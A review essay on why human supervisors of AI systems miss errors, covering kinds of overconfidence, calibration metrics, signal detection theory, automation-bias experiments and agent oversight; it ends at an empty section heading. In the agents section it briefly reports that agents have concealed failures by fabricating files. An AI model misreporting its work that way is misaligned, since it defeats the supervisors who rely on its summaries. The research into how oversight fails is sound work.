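# Overconfident human supervisors and missed errors in AI oversight

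## What does it mean for an AI supervisor to be overconfident?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system says or does, with the power to correct or stop it. For example, a radiologist might check an AI-written scan report before it reaches a patient's file, or a programmer might approve or refuse each command that a coding assistant tries to run. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The people who do the checking, called supervisors here, often miss errors. A common explanation is overconfidence, meaning that supervisors are too sure of the AI or of themselves and so check less carefully than they should. Researchers have used "overconfidence" for several different things, so testing this explanation requires specifying which meaning is intended.

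*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight that draws on psychology, law and computer science, divides the supervisor's job into monitoring and intervening. A supervisor monitors by comparing the system's outputs with some standard, and intervenes by overriding an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. To do this well, a supervisor needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it.

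Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a simple example. Claude Code is a coding assistant that, in one setting, asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command (approving it did no harm). Of the testers, 143 stopped the command and 910 let it through.

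Each of those 910 approvals is a *miss*, an AI error that the supervisor accepts. The miss rate, the share of AI errors accepted, was about 86%. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, where the supervisor rejects or wrongly changes an output that was fine. A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a tester who refused every command would have had no misses but would have been useless as a supervisor. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its testers. It says ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, but nobody knows how many of the refused 3% were harmless.

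Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly, and the testers weren't risking their own code. More importantly, nobody asked the testers how confident they were, so the experiment shows that people miss things but not why. The testers may have been overconfident, bored, or just clicking through to get paid.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

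In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to refer to three separate errors, usually assuming that all three had the same cause.

*Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated his score. About 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people. A student who guesses that she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. *Overprecision* is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. To measure it, researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. In the studies that Moore and Healy review,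 those ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

All of these apply to a supervisor. Suppose a manager plants ten errors in a batch of AI outputs and a reviewer catches five. If she thinks she caught eight, she has overestimated. If she thinks she caught more than her colleagues, who caught six each, she has overplaced herself. If she repeatedly gives narrow ranges for how many she caught, and the true number keeps falling outside them, she is overprecise.

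Overestimation and overplacement are worth separating because they can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some hard. On the hard quizzes, students overestimated themselves, scoring 0.71 on average but believing they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated themselves, scoring 8.86 but believing they had scored 8.64. Overplacement follows the opposite pattern, since people tend to think they are worse than others at hard things and better than others at easy things. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%, although the average chance had to be around half.

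Their explanation doesn't assume that people are vain. Suppose someone expects to get about five out of ten on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be very hard, and afterwards she has the feeling that she got one right. That feeling is unreliable, so she reasonably settles on an estimate between one and five, which is too high. She knows even less about how everyone else did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to five, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. If this is right, a supervisor who checks an AI system whose errors are hard to spot may overestimate how many she caught while also believing that her colleagues are better at it. Asking supervisors to compare themselves with their peers would then be a poor test of whether they overrate their own checking.

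The standard way of measuring confidence also has a flaw. About 74% of studies of overestimation, by Moore and Healy's count, ask people for the probability that they got each item right. Being too sure of a single answer is both overestimation and overprecision, and no analysis can separate the two. Asking people afterwards how many items they got right in total helps, because someone can then be too certain of a score that is too low. For supervisors, this means asking them to rate each output and then estimate how many they got right in total.

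### Overconfident in the AI, in one's own answer, or in one's own checking

Those distinctions concern the form of the error. A separate matter is what the confidence is *in*, and for supervisors this matters more.

Suppose a radiologist is checking an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, and the tool reports none. She may think the tool is 95% likely to be right. She may have read the scan herself first and be 80% sure of her own reading. She may also believe that she would catch nine out of ten of the tool's mistakes. Any of these estimates can be too high while the others are accurate.

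Overconfidence in the AI and overconfidence in oneself also lead to different mistakes. A supervisor who is too confident in the AI over-relies on it and misses errors in outputs she should have questioned. Too much confidence in her own answer has, if anything, the reverse effect. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are You Really Sure?* that people who are overconfident in their own judgement may dismiss correct AI recommendations, while underconfident people may follow wrong ones. The overconfident group under-relies on the AI and produces false alarms. So the claim that overconfident people miss more AI errors could be true of confidence in the AI but false of confidence in oneself.

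A supervisor can be overconfident in her own checking even if she is modest about her ability to answer a question alone. She may feel sure that she would notice if the AI got it wrong. That belief gives her a reason to skim and makes a second check seem like a waste of time, so it could plausibly lead her to miss errors. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output as a substitute for one's own checking, because this supervisor believes that she is checking.

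Researchers measure each kind of confidence with a different question. They measure confidence in the AI by showing people an output and asking how likely it is to be correct. To measure people's confidence in their own answers, they have to collect each answer and its confidence rating before showing the AI's output, as Ma and colleagues did in their first experiment. To measure people's confidence in their own checking, they have to ask "what share of the errors do you think you caught?" They also need to know how many errors there were, so they usually plant some.

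Approving an AI's output means judging it to be right, so a supervisor who is 90% confident in her approval is also 90% confident in the output. When she rejects an output, 90% confidence in her decision means only 10% confidence in the output. If a study pools approvals and rejections without specifying which kind of confidence it recorded, it is almost impossible to tell from its results whether supervisors were overconfident.

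### Putting a number on it

Suppose a reviewer approves 100 AI outputs and says she is 90% sure that each one is correct. Only 75 turn out to be correct, so she has missed 25 errors. Her average confidence was 90% and her accuracy was 75%, so she was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, puts the quality of such probabilities into one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

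Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of judgements, pᵢ is the stated probability that judgement i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The reviewer is off by 0.1 on each of her 75 correct approvals and by 0.9 on each of the 25 wrong ones:

(75 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.9²) / 100 = (0.75 + 20.25) / 100 = 0.21

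Had she said 75% every time, the score would have been (75 × 0.25² + 25 × 0.75²) / 100 = 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of her 15-point overconfidence. No other constant answer would have scored better than 75%. The squared form is useful because a person who wants a good score does best by stating what she really believes, and Moore and Healy paid their students by a rule from the same family for that reason.

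The improvement from 0.21 to 0.1875 didn't remove any of the 25 errors, though, because the reviewer who says 75% has approved the same outputs as the one who says 90%. More accurate confidence reduces missed errors only if the lower number leads someone to act differently, for instance by looking again or asking a colleague.

The other common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right: of all the things a well-calibrated person is 80% sure about, 80% are true. To compute ECE, researchers sort the judgements into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more judgements in them:

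ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

In this formula, nₘ is the number of judgements in bin m, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The reviewer above used only one confidence level, so she has a single bin and her ECE is 0.15.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it measures miscalibration in either direction. A reviewer who reports 90% confidence on fifty outputs and 60% on another fifty, and is right on 75% of each set, also has an ECE of 0.15. But her average confidence is 75%, equal to her accuracy, so she is not overconfident on average. Measuring overconfidence requires the signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy.

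ECE also needs a lot of data. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 40 ratings from each participant. They found that too sparse, so they computed ECE for whole groups instead. Few workplaces will have many more ratings than that from any one reviewer on cases where the right answer is known, so an individual's ECE may be unreliable.

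### Calibrated, and still no help

A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and have no idea which outputs are wrong. If he says he is 70% confident in every output he approves, and 70 out of 100 turn out to be right, his expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But his ratings are all the same, so his manager couldn't use them to choose the riskiest thirty for a second look. His ratings lack *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones.

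A colleague who is also right on 70 out of 100 says 95% on every output that is right and 65% on every one that is wrong. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 16 points, and her ECE is a poor 0.23. But the manager can find every error by pulling the 30 outputs she rated lowest. Her Brier score is better than his, 0.13 against 0.21, because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. This makes it convenient for ranking reviewers, but it doesn't show which of the two a reviewer is bad at. His 0.21 comes from perfect calibration and no discrimination, and the overconfident reviewer got the same score earlier.

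Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information. The man who always says 70% would score 0.5.

Steyvers and colleagues measured both properties in people judging answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, they were overconfident in the AI, believing the models were more accurate than they were. They were also barely better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 across the three models.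 The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that participants did not get from the explanations.

A follow-up experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when a phrase like "I am somewhat sure" replaced the explanation. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they had to give their own answers with the model's help, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Specialists might do better,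 but plenty of real supervision consists of people checking material they could not have produced themselves.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written fakes. They did little better than chance, and their confidence was both well above their accuracy and not significantly correlated with it. They got no feedback during the task, just as supervisors get none when the errors they miss are never discovered.

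### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes what supervisors do, rather than what they believe, which is what confidence ratings describe. Engineers and psychologists developed it for tasks like spotting a blip on a noisy radar screen, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people overseeing AI. The "signal" is an AI error. Every output is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

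*EduPanel* (2026) is a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts scored how much they agreed with the system's ratings, including some errors that the researchers had planted. A low agreement score on a planted error counted as catching it.

| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Hit: 44% | Miss: 56% |
| AI output is right | False alarm: 10% | Correct acceptance: 90% |

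(Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection", meaning that the observer correctly rejects the idea that there is a signal. For a supervisor that name is hopelessly confusing.)

Two things determine these rates. *Sensitivity* is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion*, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much evidence of an error she wants before she rejects. The usual formulas are

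sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the *EduPanel* experts, d′ comes to about 1.13 and c to about 0.72. A d′ of zero would mean guessing, so the experts could see something. The positive c means that they leaned towards accepting.

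A supervisor can miss fewer errors just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling errors from good outputs. Suppose that 1,000 outputs include 50 errors. At the *EduPanel* rates, she catches 22 errors, misses 28 and wrongly rejects 95 good outputs. If she keeps the same sensitivity but lowers her criterion until she catches 40 of the 50 errors, the model predicts that she will wrongly reject about 367 good outputs. That may well be worthwhile if a missed error would wipe a production database, but it makes no sense if the error is a typo.

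The AI Act also favors one side of this trade-off, perhaps unintentionally. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that Article 14 names automation bias but not the opposite fault, trusting a system too little. Providers may therefore have an incentive to build systems that nudge supervisors to overcorrect. In signal detection terms, that would shift the supervisors' criterion without changing their sensitivity.

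The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the Anthropic experiment. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have quit reading the prompts, which would lower their sensitivity, or become more willing to approve them, which would shift their criterion. We can't tell which without the false-alarm rate at each stage. Rest might help if sensitivity fell, but a shifted criterion may require changing what the supervisor expects to see.

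Overconfidence could affect either criterion or sensitivity. A supervisor who is too sure of the AI would probably want stronger evidence before rejecting its output, which is a change in criterion. A supervisor who is too sure of her own ability to spot errors may gather less evidence, which would lower her sensitivity. These are predictions from the theory, and a study has to record hits and false alarms as well as confidence to test them.

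Catch rates also depend on how hard the errors are to spot. The *EduPanel* experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. A catch rate therefore applies to a particular supervisor and a particular set of errors, and may change if either does. The experts also often recognised a bad rating without revising their own.

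### What calibration research found before AI

Psychologists had studied calibration for decades before anyone worried about supervising language models. The abstract of *Calibration of Probabilities*, the classic June 1981 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, singles out weather forecasters, who typically have several years of practice in stating probabilities, as quite well calibrated. Forecasters also learn the next day whether they were right. Expertise alone does not seem to be enough for good calibration, since Ma and colleagues cite a study that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions.

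The best-known result about ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions is the *hard-easy effect*. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers (which country has more inhabitants, Finland or Zambia?) and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right. Many later studies found the same pattern.

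Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that most of the overconfidence found in studies comes from how researchers choose questions and do the arithmetic, rather than from psychology. They gathered 130 sets of results. In 95 of them the questions were "selected", which often means that someone had picked interesting or surprising ones. In the other 35, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a natural set, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones.

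The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already objected to earlier results of this kind, arguing that people look less overconfident on random questions because those questions are easier. Juslin and colleagues responded by comparing only hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. The gap shrank but remained, with 10 points of overconfidence on selected questions and 5 on random ones. People were therefore still overconfident on hard questions that nobody had picked to mislead them, but only about half as much as the older experiments suggested.

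Experiments on AI errors nearly always use selected items, which makes supervisors' overconfidence harder to measure. Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions so that the models' confidence was spread evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice ones right. That choice may explain some of the overconfidence in the AI that the study found. A supervisor who knows an AI system from everyday use, where it is mostly right, will look overconfident on a test set where it fails much more often.

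The arithmetic problems are less obvious, and one comes from the limits of the confidence scale. A person who gets everything right cannot be overconfident, because confidence stops at 100%, and a person who gets 50% on two-choice questions cannot be underconfident, because the scale starts there. Random errors in using the scale therefore make the first person look underconfident and the second look overconfident.

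The other problem is that accuracy appears twice, once on its own and once inside the overconfidence score, which is confidence minus accuracy. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four people who are all 75% confident and truly 75% accurate. On a short test, two of them score 80% and two score 70% by chance. The first two now look 5 points underconfident and the other two 5 points overconfident, so low scores correlate perfectly with overconfidence even though nobody is biased. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the slope of the hard-easy effect fell from −0.63 to −0.20, with a margin of error that included zero.

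The same problem arises when comparing supervisors. It is also part of the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. If a researcher calculates each reviewer's overconfidence and miss rate from the same batch of outputs, reviewers who did badly by chance will score high on both. One way to avoid this is to measure confidence and accuracy on one batch and count misses on another.

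## How do human supervisors miss AI errors?

To catch an AI error, a supervisor has to look at the output, know enough to recognise the error, trust what she sees over what the machine reports, and do all this before the decision is due. Her attention also tends to drift when errors are rare. Overconfidence could contribute at any of these points, but a supervisor whose confidence is accurate can also fail in most of these ways.

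### Not looking

*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a flight simulator. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. When people overlook a problem because a machine didn't flag it, Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier call it an *omission error*.

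Researchers call the failure to monitor a machine closely enough *complacency*. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. They argued that complacency overlaps with automation bias because both depend on where people direct their attention.

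Skitka's students were not, on average, overconfident in the aid. She had told them that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it, and they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the scores were 83 and 72. A student who wanted a high score and also had a target to track had a decent reason to rely on the aid instead of checking the gauges.

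Skitka's text and her table of correlations contradict each other on whether the students who trusted the aid most also missed the most events. She didn't ask the students whether they thought they would notice an unannounced event, so their confidence in their own checking is unknown.

### Looking, but taking the machine's word

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, for example to respond to a gauge that was not in its red zone. The students could see the gauge, and all of them remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. They still followed 3.92 of the six instructions on average, and 23% followed all six. Acting on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is called a *commission error*.

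People may commit these errors because they stop checking halfway, give contrary evidence too little weight, or look at a reading without taking it in. Only underweighting the evidence clearly involves a belief that the machine is right. In a later experiment, Skitka warned some students about both kinds of error. Those students made on average 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. This may be because a warning can remind people to question a message they see but can't alert them to an event that nobody announced.

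Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots used to computerised cockpits through simulated flights with automation failures. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but making pilots accountable as part of the experiment made no significant difference. The pilots also tended to falsely remember cues they would have expected to see. A supervisor who misremembered in this way would sincerely report that she had checked. Her high confidence in her checking would then be partly a result of the miss, and researchers who asked about confidence afterwards could easily mistake it for the cause.

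*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and gave the other 22 unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group scored the answers.

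Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the drop in them was about twice as large. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the physicians given errors never received, and we can't tell whether they would have done better alone.

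Careful checking can also go wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. For each of 16 questions, the physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could then change their original answer.

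In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They abandoned it in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These physicians read the evidence before they accepted the error, but convincing citations were not assigned at random, and harder questions may have made the citations more convincing and the physicians less sure.

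A physician who deliberately swaps a right answer for CORA's wrong one must think CORA is more likely to be right. That belief is mistaken in this case, but it may be well calibrated over many cases. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong, and CORA was right in 171 of them (78%). A physician who was 78% confident in CORA in each of these decisions would have been perfectly calibrated. If she had followed it every time, she would have missed all 48 of the errors it made in them.

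### When errors are rare

Bainbridge (1983) discussed the limits of human monitoring in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Citing older vigilance research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should watch for unlikely faults, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

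Loss of vigilance lowers a supervisor's sensitivity. Rare errors also give her a reason to shift her criterion towards accepting, even if she stays fully alert. In signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. Take a supervisor with the sensitivity of the *EduPanel* experts, a d′ of 1.13, who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 output in 20 is wrong, her best criterion catches about 50% of the errors. If the AI improves until only 1 output in 100 is wrong, her best criterion catches about 7%.

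She has judged the AI's accuracy correctly in both situations, so she isn't overconfident in it. In every 1,000 outputs, her old criterion would catch 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly reject about 127 good outputs. Her new one catches fewer than 1 error and wrongly rejects about 5 good outputs. The calculation assumes that she can't improve her sensitivity by looking harder, and that she has correctly judged how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is really a thousand times as bad, catching 7% of errors would be a terrible result. But she would then have misjudged the stakes, and more accurate confidence in the AI would not correct that.

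Real supervisors sometimes do much better with rare errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI model's predictions. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy got worse after the AI's help in 32 observations, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 of those. These counts leave out errors that the pathologists would have made anyway, so 12 out of 120 is not a full miss rate. Even so, the pathologists were far from approving whatever appeared on the screen. Their job requires them to examine the tissue, which may have protected them.

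### Not knowing enough, or not having time

Some supervisors look carefully and still can't recognise the error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

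Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers overcame, but the most experienced group still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a usable product would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

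A junior reader who knows she is a beginner has good reason to defer to the AI system. Her low self-confidence is accurate, and it leads her to accept more of the system's errors. She would be overconfident only if she also believed she could spot those errors. Whether beginners usually believe this is part of the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect.

Bainbridge argued that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's unclear why it should be good enough to review them one by one. Bainbridge called reviewing each decision "an impossible task" and thought operators could at most judge whether the computer's decisions looked broadly acceptable.

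She also noted that a computer can make decisions faster than a person can check them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined time pressure in an experiment with medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with the AI, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a right judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases where the advice was good, so 7% is not the rate at which experts missed AI errors. The rate stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but when experts followed wrong advice, their answers ended up further from the truth. The researchers discarded so much data that they could offer only descriptive statistics for this comparison, so it is weak evidence that time pressure matters.

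A supervisor who runs out of time may miss errors without being overconfident, because she may know that she hasn't checked properly. Overconfidence could also make her hurry when she doesn't have to. A study could tell these two cases apart only if it recorded both how long supervisors took and how long they were allowed.

### One accuracy score can hide two opposite changes

A supervisor's overall accuracy combines two very different numbers. One is her accuracy on items where the model is right, and the other is her accuracy on items where it is wrong. If a is the share of items that the model gets right, then

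overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

AI help can raise one and lower the other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The items resemble work someone supervising AI might do, such as checking facts, deciding whether a model is lying or judging whether an agent's plan is safe. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people and models would both make plenty of mistakes. For each item, they usually took the most common answer among three raters.

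Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. In another form of help, Google's Gemini broke each question into subtasks, filled in the answers for which its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

| | Overall accuracy | When the model is right | When the model is wrong |
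|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Help from Sonnet (three candidates) | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Help from Gemini (subtasks) | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

(The figures for when the model is right follow from the other results that Shi and colleagues report.)

Sonnet's help barely changed the raters' overall accuracy, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong, where human supervision is most needed, fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Gemini's help slightly raised their overall accuracy, but their accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell by almost as much as it had with Sonnet.

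With a more accurate model, overall accuracy would do more to hide the errors that raters miss. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Suppose the raters' accuracy stayed the same on items the model got right and on items it got wrong. The model's help would then start to raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 69% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, its help would raise overall accuracy from about 74% to about 80%, even though raters would still correct far fewer of its errors than they would without help. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that its supervisors were improving.

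Raters often failed to pick the right answer from a list of candidates. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one in a dataset about lying models, and 16% did in a dataset of emotional conversations. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Presumably the wrong answer and its rationale looked better. When Gemini helped raters, it was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to them, but in a dataset about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

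Without help, raters correctly judged 89.7% of agents' detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters missed more unsafe plans but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that at least part of the change came from their becoming more willing to approve plans.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions are observational and don't establish that the help caused the differences. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the model's. They sorted items by whether the model got them right in a separate test, where its answer could differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web in that test but not while helping raters. On one of them, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy fell by 26.3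 points with Sonnet's help, and some of that drop may reflect poor advice that Sonnet gave because it couldn't search.

The unassisted raters were right on 12.7% of items where Sonnet was wrong, and Sonnet was right on another 15.5% where the raters were wrong. A perfect routing rule, which picks the right answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet gave it, would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, statistical adjustment and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 points worse than using the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

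The routers failed largely because confidence didn't separate correct answers from errors well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among human raters had an AUC of 0.64. Better calibration didn't necessarily make the scores better at identifying errors. Raters who had Gemini's help also reported higher confidence, so a router that compared confidence chose their answers more often. Its results were 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted raters, a difference within the margin of error.

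### What changes with agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching and editing files and running commands, and its supervisor is often the person who wanted the task done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. Their position paper relies more on earlier automation research and users' own accounts than on new measurements of missed errors.

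Agents ask for approval repeatedly, and after enough harmless requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, a term already common among agent developers. As with Anthropic's testers, it could reflect lost vigilance, a shift in criterion or both.

The record of what an agent did is also very long. It can include the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and their settings, and its messages to other agents, all produced faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts are usually reasonable, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the error. The agent's own summary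 may not help either, since researchers have observed agents concealing failures, for instance by fabricating files.

Supervisors can also miss errors because they lose skill. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may no longer be good at running it by the time she has to take over, when something has already gone wrong. She will also lack a feel for the current situation, which operators of manual plants used to get by coming in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about programmers who review code they no longer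 write.

Skill loss could also create overconfidence. If a programmer gets worse at finding bugs but still thinks she is as good at it as before, she becomes overconfident, and a confidence rating from the year she started would not show this.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a person judges a search result after it appears, whereas an agent's supervisor has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan in progress, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair point about the difficulty of the job, but to measure how much supervisors deteriorate, someone would have to follow the same people for months and count the planted errors they miss.

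They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make later errors harder to notice. This is a hypothesis, and the loop could arise without anyone wanting the supervisors to fail.

### Rejecting good output

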